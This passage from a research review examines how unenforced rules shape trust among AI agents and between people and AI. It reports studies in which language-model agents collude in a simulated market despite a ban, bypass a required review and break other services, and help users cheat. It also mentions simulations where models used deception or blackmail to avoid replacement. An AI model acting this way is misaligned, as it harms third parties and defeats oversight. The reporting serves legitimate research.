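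In the first situation, 60% of members were punishers, everyone was already fairly sure of this, and silly rules only did damage. A member gains 0.1 on average from each important encounter (0.2 as the victim, which happens half the time). With a fee of 0.02 per encounter and nine silly encounters for every important one, a punisher loses 0.2 in fees to gain 0.1. At this fee, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed, while those with few kept their members.

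The second situation was a sudden loss of confidence. The share of punishers was still 60%, and members still began with that estimate, but they based it on a count of 1.2 punishers to 0.8 non-punishers instead of 30 to 20. A single encounter with a non-punisher would lower their estimate to 40%, compared with 59% for a member with the longer record. A few unlucky encounters could therefore drive people out of a sound group. Silly rules helped here as long as the fee was low. About 75% of groups in which nine in ten encounters involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Where silly rules were rarer, even the surviving groups lost most of their members.

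In the third situation confidence was equally low, but only 40% of members were punishers, so members were worse off staying. Groups with many silly rules fell apart within a few time steps, while the others took much longer. Frequent, low-stakes evidence about enforcement made members' confidence more accurate, which helps a group with enough punishers but causes one with too few to collapse quickly.

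Staying is closer to assurance than to trust, because members are betting that bystanders will punish violations. It still resembles trust in that members can lose by staying.

The result depends on the assumption that the same people punish violations of both kinds of rule. Otherwise, seeing trivial violations go unpunished tells people little about whether serious ones will be punished. In Groningen, where the police tolerate litter but not theft, somebody who judged the risk of stealing by the amount of litter would be mistaken. Punishers in the model also never change, whereas real people seem to take their cue from others on when to punish, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of how people learn a group's unwritten rules about punishment. People who often see violations go unpunished may therefore become less willing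 to object themselves, which would make the problem worse than in the model.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also raise but do not answer the question of what would happen if many artificial agents joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. For example, if many self-driving cars took no part in the trivial customs of the road, human drivers might have less evidence about whether anyone upholds the rules that matter.

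### Practice at punishing

The members of that model already know how to punish and obey. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) simulates agents that had to learn both by trial and error. Eight agents at a time moved around a small two-dimensional world and ate berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent ate one, every further berry was worth only 1 point to it. By then the agent had usually eaten many others, so it was hard to tell which berry had poisoned it.

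The experiment had three versions. The first had no rules. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it changed colour to the others but not to itself. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo. Any agent could fire a beam at another, and the target lost 35 points. The shooter gained 15 points if the target had broken a taboo and lost 20 if it had not.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, because they could connect the berry with a penalty soon after the meal much more easily than with an illness that came later. They learned faster when a harmless berry was also taboo. Groups with this extra taboo earned more in total during the middle of training, even after subtracting the losses from the additional punishment, but had no clear advantage early or late in training.

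Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice. Agents in the version with two taboos saw more violations early on and became better at catching violators, a skill that works for any rule. To test this, they placed single agents in a room containing only one other object. Agents that had trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a violator and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

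Here, silly rules help agents become competent enforcers, a different benefit from the one in *Legible Normativity*, where they help members judge whether others enforce the rules. The simulation also suggests that leaving violations unpunished does another kind of harm, because newcomers who break a rule without consequence may never learn that it exists. However, the simulation measured compliance and earnings, not trust. The experimenters also chose which berries were taboo and built in the reward for punishing, so the results do not explain why anyone would start to enforce a rule.

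### How language-model agents withdraw trust

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust among language-model agents directly, by making it expensive to check a teammate's work. Four agents have to escape from a room with a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one part. For the other parts it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round an agent has three options:

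- It can pass.
- It can pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
- It can volunteer a complete password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape and keep their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random, so the team cannot keep checking forever. Three agents run on the model under test. The fourth follows a script, and Chen chooses the games in which it gives a wrong answer.

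The scripted teammate's wrong answers are arithmetic errors rather than norm violations, and the others cannot punish it. The experiment is good evidence of how agents respond to an unreliable partner, but they might respond differently to one that breaks a rule and goes unpunished.

An agent that does not check a teammate is risking its survival on that teammate's answer, which fits the definition of trust used here well. Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

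| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When the teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. GPT-5.4-mini, which checked little to begin with, cut it by about 40%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

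An error in the first game made four of the models more cautious in later games. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it would with strangers. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it did with a teammate that made no errors, so Chen's conclusion that an early error holds trust back does not apply to every model.

Established trust could also break down. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong twice, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks per game over the games the teammate got right, compared with 1.3 with a flawless teammate. Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2.

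The models differed in whom they checked after the early error. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the scripted teammate, compared with 7% when it had no memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models kept their share at about a quarter, as expected if checks were spread evenly over the four puzzles. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focus on the teammate that made the error, while the Claude models check the whole team again.

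The contrast is less sharp in comparison with a team that has never made an error. Multiplying the number of checks by these shares roughly shows where the additional checks went. About a third of GPT-5.1's went to teammates that had done nothing wrong, as did just over half of Opus's and nearly two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. One member's failures can therefore reduce trust in the others somewhat. Uncertainty may be part of the reason, because players are never told who was wrong, and a failed password does not show which of its four parts was incorrect.

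Trust took longer to return than to form. A teammate with a clean record earned it within a few games. After an error, checking declined gradually as correct answers accumulated, but for most models it did not fall back to its lowest level within the eleven games. The resident in the garden needed three uneventful visits to make up for one sighting, which shows that even a perfectly rational observer can be slow to trust again.

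Rational updating explains less well how the models reacted to the timing of errors. Chen compared a teammate that was wrong in games 1 and 2 with one that was wrong in games 1 and 5. An observer who counted errors would be at least as wary of the teammate with the more recent one. Sonnet instead aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate whose errors came together and 24% at the one whose errors were spread out. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Clustering affected whom these models suspected, but the total number of checks was almost the same in both cases.

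The agents carry a written summary from one game to the next, and Chen suggests that they are more likely to describe a teammate as unreliable after two errors in a row than after two spread-out errors. This is plausible, but there was an exception when the errors came in games 4 and 5. Opus then aimed 27% of its checks at the teammate, less than when the errors were spread out. That average includes the three games before the first error, which may account for some of the difference. The samples are small, with ten runs for each pattern of errors and five for the flawless teammate.

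Too little trust reduced survival in this game. Across the runs with errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 5.6 times per game, and its agents survived 44% of the time. Nearly all of its deaths happened because nobody had volunteered a password. GPT-5.1 checked 1.9 times per game and survived 84% of the time. Distrust was harmful partly because, under the game's rules, an agent dies in every round when nobody acts. With a milder penalty for waiting, the same caution might have helped.

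## What AI agents do with rules that carry no penalty

The agents in Chen's escape game checked their teammates more after one of them made an error. Unenforced rules could make agents wary of each other in the same way, but only if agents often break those rules. Researchers have measured compliance with such rules and reactions to violations in a simulated market, on a social network for AI agents and in shared software projects. These studies did not measure trust.

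### A ban on collusion, with and without fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Institutional AI*. Language-model agents managed two competing firms in a simulated market. Both firms could make the same two products, and every round each firm decided how much of each product to make. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw the results of past rounds and kept notes.

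Two firms in this position can earn more by dividing the market, so that each sells one product and leaves the other to its rival. This is a form of collusion that raises prices for customers. The table shows what the firms would earn per round, using the demand and costs from an earlier study that the experiment replicates. Each firm makes one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are the reverse. The price of a product is 100 minus half the total quantity.

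| What the firms do | Your profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete in both products | 1,444 | 1,444 |
| Each sells only its cheaper product | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| You also sell the rival's product, but the rival keeps to its own | 2,000 | 1,200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which colluding means cooperating. So, unlike most norms discussed so far, the ban works only if it makes the two players cooperate less.

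Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No rule.** The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit.
- **Written ban.** The instructions also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production. They mentioned that conduct might be monitored, but nothing happened to violators.
- **Enforcement.** Instead of the written ban, agents received a notice every round about the conduct that a monitoring program was looking for, and about their own standing. The program first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a firm's profit for the round. It could also suspend a firm.

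The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using three models and every pairing of them. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialised and how much more one firm dominated each product than under normal competition.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71% | 69% | 24% |
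| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban on collusion made so little difference that chance could easily explain it. Enforcement had a large effect, although the threat of penalties alone did not stop the agents from colluding. The program imposed 427 fines, and only 9 of the 90 runs had no warning or sanction.

The averages hide differences between models. The table gives the scores for pairs in which both firms used the same model.

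| Model | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it. Perhaps the agents got the idea of dividing the market from the ban's description of it, but the experiment did not test this. Each score is an average of only 15 runs, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

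Fines may not explain the whole effect of enforcement. The notices also advised agents on how to regain good standing, such as by producing both products, and some agents may simply have followed that advice. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered. The program also fined firms for much the same patterns that raised their collusion score, so an agent could have lowered its score by spreading its production over both products without competing much harder.

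No outsider enforced the firms' collusion either. Half of the pairs without a rule colluded severely, even though a firm could gain 200 in the example above by moving into its rival's product. But the rival could retaliate in the next round, whereas breaking the ban carried no penalty.

### Rules on a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. People set the agents up, mostly with an open-source program called OpenClaw. Every 30 minutes, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. Other files contain rules and general advice.

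Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. Moltbook advised agents to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers, but attached no penalty to ignoring this. Agents mostly did ignore it:

- 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and all 6.7 million comments together received 1,084 downvotes.
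- Only 3.3% of interactions between pairs of agents went both ways, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.
- About 28% of the posts and comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues classified were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten authors produced a fifth of this material, and they received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

The share of harmful content is approximate, because software labeled other posts based on 44,376 that people had checked. Still, other agents clearly did not use their votes to punish harmful content.

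Moltbook changed its files several times, so Zerhoudi and colleagues could compare agents' behaviour before and after each change. They conclude that hard limits changed behaviour immediately, but agents ignored soft guidance until it became a step in the checklist. The table shows the main changes.

| Date (2026) | Change | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | Posts and comments per new agent that day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
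| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| About 1 March | Instruction not to post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| About 1 March | Checklist step to upvote whatever the agent enjoys | Comments with an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| About 1 March | Top priority for replying to activity on one's own posts | Discussions in which the author took part | 13.1% | 12.7% |

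The results only partly fit this conclusion. The cryptocurrency ban and the instruction to post less were written instructions without a penalty, yet large changes followed both. The checklist step on upvoting had a tiny effect, and making replies a priority had none. The data cover only four days after these last changes, so agents may have responded more later.

Cryptocurrency posts on Moltbook fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because agents were posting less about everything. The share later dropped to 15%, then rose to 53% after Moltbook introduced a test for new posts and relaxed its advice on following other agents.

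The limits on new agents can't fully explain the first row of the table either, because they allowed 20 comments on the first day and the average fell from about 29 to 0.4. A different kind of newcomer probably contributed, since large numbers of automated token posts began to appear at about the same time.

The Moltbook data are therefore some evidence that agents rarely police each other unless told to, but weak evidence that only hard limits work. The figures describe the platform's first weeks, and its agents may behave differently now.

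### When agents object to violations

Some agents did complain about the token posts, which contained short pieces of code for trading a token and often appeared in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Agents published 356,389 of these posts on 9 February alone. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 886 posts discussing them in unrelated communities, of which 305 were complaints. Complaints even came from 30 communities that had received no token posts.

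Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions, such as telling others to run a program, drew warnings in replies more often than other posts did. They interpret the warnings as agents enforcing norms, but no rule prohibited giving instructions. They also identified warnings by searching for words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which may come up more often when agents discuss how to run software.

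Feng and colleagues found clearer objections to misconduct, but these complaints were rare. Agents published roughly 600,000 token posts in the first month, or about 2,000 for each complaint. The true ratio is probably lower, because the count leaves out complaints in comments.

Such an objection is a sanction only if it leaves the violator worse off. Scolding is unpleasant for most people and can damage their standing, so Ostrom counted it as a verbal sanction. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a way to test this for AI agents without assuming that they have feelings. Other agents' reactions maintain a norm only if they affect something the violator acts as if it cares about. A researcher would therefore remove the agents' means of affecting each other and see whether they stopped following the norm. Anagnou and Salge add that the test must measure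 actions, since an agent may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before.

Neither study of objections on Moltbook included such a test, and the complaints may have had little effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and the checklist had no step for reading replies until March. Many agents that posted about tokens may never have processed a complaint. The large share of cryptocurrency posts in late February also suggests that objections did not stop them.

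Some evidence suggests that agents respond to approval. Feng and colleagues found that agents, especially popular ones, tended to post more after their most upvoted post. If approval matters to them, disapproval might too. But the agents may have posted more for other reasons, and they hardly ever used downvotes.

A complaint can still influence bystanders by supporting what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, the belief that others think the rule should be followed. But if the violator carries on, the complaint also gives bystanders evidence that breaking the rule carries no penalty.

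### Workplace rules that agents followed and broke

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had pairs of agents work on shared software projects. Each agent had its own task and owned certain files. The system prevented agents from editing each other's files, and an agent that needed a change in one was supposed to ask a reviewer. After two tasks, the reviewer became unavailable. The file's owner could still make the change as a favour, but this bypassed the review.

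Owners often did favours even though they gained nothing from them. GPT-6-Luna did so in about 70% of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 42–60%, Gemini-3.7-Flash in 34–43% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 29%. In some tasks, the obvious change broke an absent team's service, although a safe alternative existed. In these tasks, 44% of favours broke that service. Claude was an exception and almost always found the safe alternative.

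Choudhury and colleagues then gave GPT-6-Luna stricter rules, again with no penalty for breaking them. In a new set of 20 runs without these rules, agents asked the owner directly in 42.5% of tasks, and owners did favours in 86%.

One rule required agents to send requests only to the reviewer. Direct requests stopped, but owners still did favours in 61% of tasks because they saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. The agents had obeyed the rule, which restricted how they asked for help but not whether they gave it.

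Under another rule, agents were to edit only what their own task required, and they stopped doing favours completely. Owners still finished all their own tasks, but the agents that needed help could hardly finish theirs while the reviewer was unavailable.

These results are good evidence that agents can follow an unenforced rule even when it means completing fewer tasks. Agents that sent their requests only to the reviewer completed 61% of their tasks, compared with 86% before. They may not have foreseen this drop, but they kept to the rule throughout the later tasks.

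Choudhury and colleagues also tried to make favours safer without prohibiting them. They either penalised harmful favours or told agents afterwards what had gone wrong, without a penalty. The last column is the product of the other two, which is the share of all tasks in which a favour caused harm.

| Measure | Tasks with a favour | Favours that caused harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
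| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| List of edited files after a failure | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Exact cause of the failure | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

Telling agents about the cause worked about as well as penalizing them, so ignorance probably caused much of the harm. An agent that does not know a change will break somebody's service cannot avoid the penalty by following the rules more carefully. A plain instruction to edit only what their own task required worked better than either measure, although it also ruled out harmless help.

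All these interventions used a single model. The differences between models in the main experiment suggest that others might respond differently.

### Whether training matters more than penalties

Another explanation for these results is that training, rather than a penalty, determines whether a model keeps a rule. Developers train models to follow instructions, and models may continue to do so when nobody rewards them. In a further test by Choudhury and colleagues, owners had so few turns to act that they did no favours. When told to help where possible, they did favours in 87% of tasks, even though they still had nothing to gain.

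Different models behave differently under the same rules, as we would expect if training matters. Claude did fewer than half as many favours as GPT-6-Luna, and the written ban on collusion appeared to restrain Grok-4 Fast but not GPT-5 Mini.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated groups of AI agents that shared a lake. Some agents started with a norm of preserving the fish and others with a norm of maximising their catch. When fish were plentiful, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted, and the mix of initial norms explained 2%. When fish were scarce, the figures were 6% and 2%. Models from the same company tended to have similar norms, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to how each company trains its models. However, the agents could punish each other,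 so the simulation does not show what they would have done without penalties.

Anagnou and Salge explain how a model can follow a norm that nobody around it enforces. In one experiment they review, models often gave up a correct answer when a prompt listed several other participants who had all given the same wrong one. Those participants were only text and could not reward or punish anybody. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the models reproduced a habit of conformity from human writing. People had maintained that habit in communities where conforming had consequences.

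Training can involve enforcement. Developers often reward a model for answers that people prefer, and Anagnou and Salge accept that this is a way of maintaining a norm. The rewards stop when the model goes into use, but the behaviour may continue, just as an adult may keep a rule that their parents once enforced. A rule that carries no penalty today may therefore have been enforced during training.

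The companion paper to the market experiment, also called *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), argues that trained principles and written rules are not enough, because capable agents are likely to treat both as optional when they get in the way of a goal. Its evidence includes simulations in which models used deception or blackmail to achieve a goal or avoid being replaced, even while acknowledging that they were violating a policy. It therefore proposes changing agents' incentives through monitoring and sanctions, as the market experiment did.

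The experiments contradict the strongest version of either view. In the market, enforcement lowered the collusion score by 0.8 to 1.6 points compared with the written ban in all six pairings. The models were the same in both conditions, so their training cannot explain the difference, although the advice in the notices might explain part of it. In the software projects, however, a rule without a penalty eliminated favours.

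The most likely reason for the difference is that some rules conflicted with the agent's goal more than others. The market agents were told to maximise profit, and obeying the ban would have reduced it. File owners lost nothing by leaving a colleague's problem alone. People behaved similarly. Most waited at a red light, but they contributed less and less to a common pot. This explanation is untested, because no experiment here kept the model and the rule the same while varying only how much the agent stood to gain by breaking the rule.

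An agent that keeps a rule because of its training is trustworthy in that respect, whereas fines give its partner assurance that doesn't depend on trustworthiness. But trustworthiness is useful to a partner only if the partner can recognise it, and an agent often doesn't know which model it is dealing with. Knowing that a written ban existed would have done little to help it predict collusion, since one model appeared to collude less under the ban and another more. Knowing that the ban was enforced would have helped more, because enforcement reduced collusion in every pairing.

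## How unenforced norms affect trust between people and AI agents

People treat machines partly as they treat each other. They are often polite to computers and return their favours, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. But Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return.

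Norms between people often survive without formal penalties because breaking them brings guilt, gossip or an angry look. Someone who cheats a machine may face none of these, so a norm that people enforce informally among themselves could go unenforced when one party is an AI agent.

### Trust in groups that include bots

Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, measured trust directly. In their main experiment, 3,761 people played a game for money with four roles:

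1. A Helper receives money and either splits it equally with a Beneficiary, who has none, or keeps it all.
2. If the Helper keeps it, a Punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to make the Helper lose half.
3. A Trustor learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return.

The Trustor was always a person, but in some versions a bot played one of the other roles, and everyone knew this. The table shows how much of their money Trustors sent to Helpers.

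| Helper and Beneficiary | Sent if the Helper shared | Sent if the Helper kept it all | Trust gained by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 68% | 14% | 54 points |
| Person and bot | 63% | 27% | 36 points |
| Bot and person | Not given | Not given | 45 points |

People who refused to share with a bot lost less trust than people who refused to share with another person. Punishers also acted against fewer of them, 27% compared with 48% of those who refused a person. Fewer people shared with a bot (59%) than with a person (86%).

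Punishment alone cannot explain why so many people shared. Helpers who refused a person could expect to lose 24% of their money (a 48% chance of losing half), and those who refused a bot about 14%, whereas sharing cost them 50%. Helpers who shared to gain money must have expected the gain to come from the Trustor. Many had other motives. When everyone was human, 47% of participants cited moral or similar principles, compared with 21% when the Beneficiary was a bot.

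Punishers also gained little trust by enforcing the norm on a bot's behalf. They gained 21 points by punishing someone who had refused a person, but only 5 by punishing someone who had refused a bot. Bots that punished people gained 19 points, about as much as human Punishers did, so participants seem to have accepted bots as enforcers more readily than as victims.

Makovi and colleagues argue that people trust norm-followers less in mixed groups because they are unsure whether others think the norm applies there. Bicchieri calls this kind of belief about what others think a normative expectation. In a separate study with 2,514 people, Trustors who believed that more participants approved of sharing said they would place more additional trust in Helpers who shared. Each 10-percentage-point increase in perceived approval went with a gain of about 2.6 points in that additional trust. This held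 after adjusting for how many Helpers they thought actually shared, but the Trustors' choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake.

Two further experiments tested whether perceived agreement causes trust, with mixed results. In one, Trustors from the main experiment returned about a year later and read that 93% of people thought Helpers should share. The trust that bots gained by sharing rose from 44 to 55 points, but the trust gained by people who shared with bots did not clearly change. The other experiment randomly assigned Trustors to read a similar message or none. People who shared with bots gained more trust from Trustors who read the message than from those who did not (46 points compared with 37), but bots did not.

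Makovi and colleagues also left out Trustors who did not believe the message, which weakens the randomized comparison, because people who believe such a message may be more trusting anyway. The experiments are fairly good evidence that people are less trusting in groups with bots, and weaker evidence that uncertainty about norms is the reason. The experiments did not vary whether anyone could punish.

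### Rewards and punishments between people and supposed machines

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, did vary this, though they measured cooperation rather than trust. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. All the players were human, but the experimenters told some of them that their three partners were machines. Real machines might have played differently, so this deception ensured that any difference came from people's beliefs about their partners.

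The table shows how many more tokens people contributed when they believed that their partners were human. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| What players could do after each round | Gap in contributions |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See this and reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See this and punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
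| See this and either reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions in both kinds of group, so people still gave less to supposed machines. The gap disappeared only when players could use both. Compared with having just one, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to known humans by 1.0 token. The drop for humans could easily be due to chance, but if it was real, about a third of the narrowing came from people giving less to humans.

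Players used only 2–4% of their opportunities to punish, so the threat probably mattered more than the punishments themselves. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to cut their contributions, as if testing how little they could give and still get rewarded. They stopped doing this when others could also punish them. Makovi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs another test.

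The gap may be smaller in groups that mix people and machines. When the experimenters told players that only one or two of their partners were machines, contributions were no different from those in all-human groups. Similarly, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when players received only anonymous, group-level feedback, group behaviour predicted cooperation, but a partner's label as human or AI did not.

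### People who trust AI agents and then exploit them

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they feel free to take advantage of machines. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, separated these explanations by asking people in the United States what they expected and what they chose.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or trust the second. The second player can then honour that trust, which gives both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Participants played once, either with a person or with an AI agent that cooperated as often as people had.

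| | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| First players who trusted | 74% | 78% |
| Second players who expected to be trusted | 79% | 83% |
| Second players who honoured trust | 75% | 34% |

People trusted the AI agent as much as they trusted a person, but were far less trustworthy towards it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also expected similar behaviour from people and AI agents, but 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI agent.

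Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people just wanted to beat the machine. In another game, players who defected against a cooperative partner would earn more than that partner but less than if they had cooperated. Here 80% cooperated with the AI agent and 86% with a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. People exploited the AI agent mainly when they could gain by doing so.

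An AI agent that applied Coleman's rule would soon stop trusting these people. The first player risks 30 points to gain 40, so trusting scores more on average than ending the game if the other player honours that trust more than 43% of the time. People did so 75% of the time when the first player was human, but only 34% of the time when it was an AI agent. At that rate, the agent would have averaged 24 points by trusting and 30 by ending the game.

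The behaviour is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. There, 56% of second players honoured an AI agent's trust and 66% honoured a person's. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest real difference. At a rate of 56%, an AI agent would do better by trusting people than by not trusting them.

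Guilt may explain part of the contrast. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI agent reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. People who feel no guilt have little other reason to follow the norm, because the agents in these games could not retaliate or tell anyone.

People may also think no norm applies because keeping points from a program harms nobody. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, 2023) found that participants returned favours much more when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings. AI agents that book, buy or negotiate usually act for somebody, so the American results may overstate how badly people would treat them, as long as people remember whom the agent represents.

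How much people cooperate with an AI agent also depends on how the agent behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether that partner was a machine. They cooperated with agents designed to be fair about as much as with humans. They cooperated less with selfish agents, and also less with agents that nearly always cooperated, which they could exploit without losing anything.

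### Cheating through an AI agent

In those games, the AI agent was the possible victim. An AI agent can also help a person cheat a third party, who then has to decide whether to trust the pair.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could gain by exaggerating, and nobody faced a penalty for lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a simple program.

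| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Honesty fell most when people could get the program to cheat without saying exactly how. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less like one's own doing. The results were nearly the same when people could choose whether to delegate.

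When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they requested about as much cheating from human assistants as from AI ones. In the die-roll task and a similar one about declaring taxable income, human assistants carried out only about 25–40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

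In the die-roll task, 55 of 390 people (14%) asked the AI assistant to cheat fully. At that rate, about 140 of every 1,000 people would ask for this, and human assistants would carry out fewer than 60 of these requests, while the models would carry out more than 130. A person who receives a report from someone's human assistant has some protection because the assistant has a conscience. This protection doesn't come from an authority or a sanction, and it disappears if the assistant does whatever its user asks.

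Köbis and colleagues then added written rules without penalties. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on three of the four models, which still mostly cheated in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. This resembles the software projects in the previous section, where a precise rule about which files to edit stopped favours completely. But a developer cannot write a separate ban for every way of cheating. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old, and current ones may refuse more often.

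Reputation did not favor honest assistants in this setting. In a supplementary study, people who could see assistants' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest assistants. They were also more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The users wanted an assistant that would cheat for them, though the people being cheated would have wanted an honest one.

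### How driving assistance ended turn-taking

A machine can also change how two people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people steer small robot cars over the internet. Players drove towards each other in pairs on a single-lane road, and each earned up to $1.50 per round for arriving quickly. They crashed if neither left the road, but leaving it cut a car's speed by 75%. Over ten rounds, the fair solution was to take turns giving way.

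Some cars braked automatically before a collision, and others swerved automatically at the last moment. Half of the pairs could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you". The table shows how often players took turns.

| Assistance | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
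| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The steering assistance removed the penalty for refusing to give way. Suppose an undisturbed drive is worth 10 and swerving reduces that value by 4. Without assistance, two drivers who both refuse get nothing, so each has a reason to yield if the other will not. If the car swerves by itself, with the same reduction, a driver who refuses gets 6 when the other also refuses and 10 when the other yields. A driver who yields gets 6 either way, so yielding never leaves a driver better off than refusing.

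Incentives don't explain everything, though. With both kinds of assistance, an automatic swerve was slower than a deliberate one, so players would still have earned the most by taking turns. But they rarely took turns, even with messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people no longer saw avoiding a collision as a problem they had to solve together.

The loss of turn-taking did not lower the players' earnings. Among pairs with messages, those with steering assistance earned about 65 cents per round, and those without it earned 56 cents. Losing a norm does not always reduce welfare, since some norms exist only to prevent a harm that a machine can prevent better.

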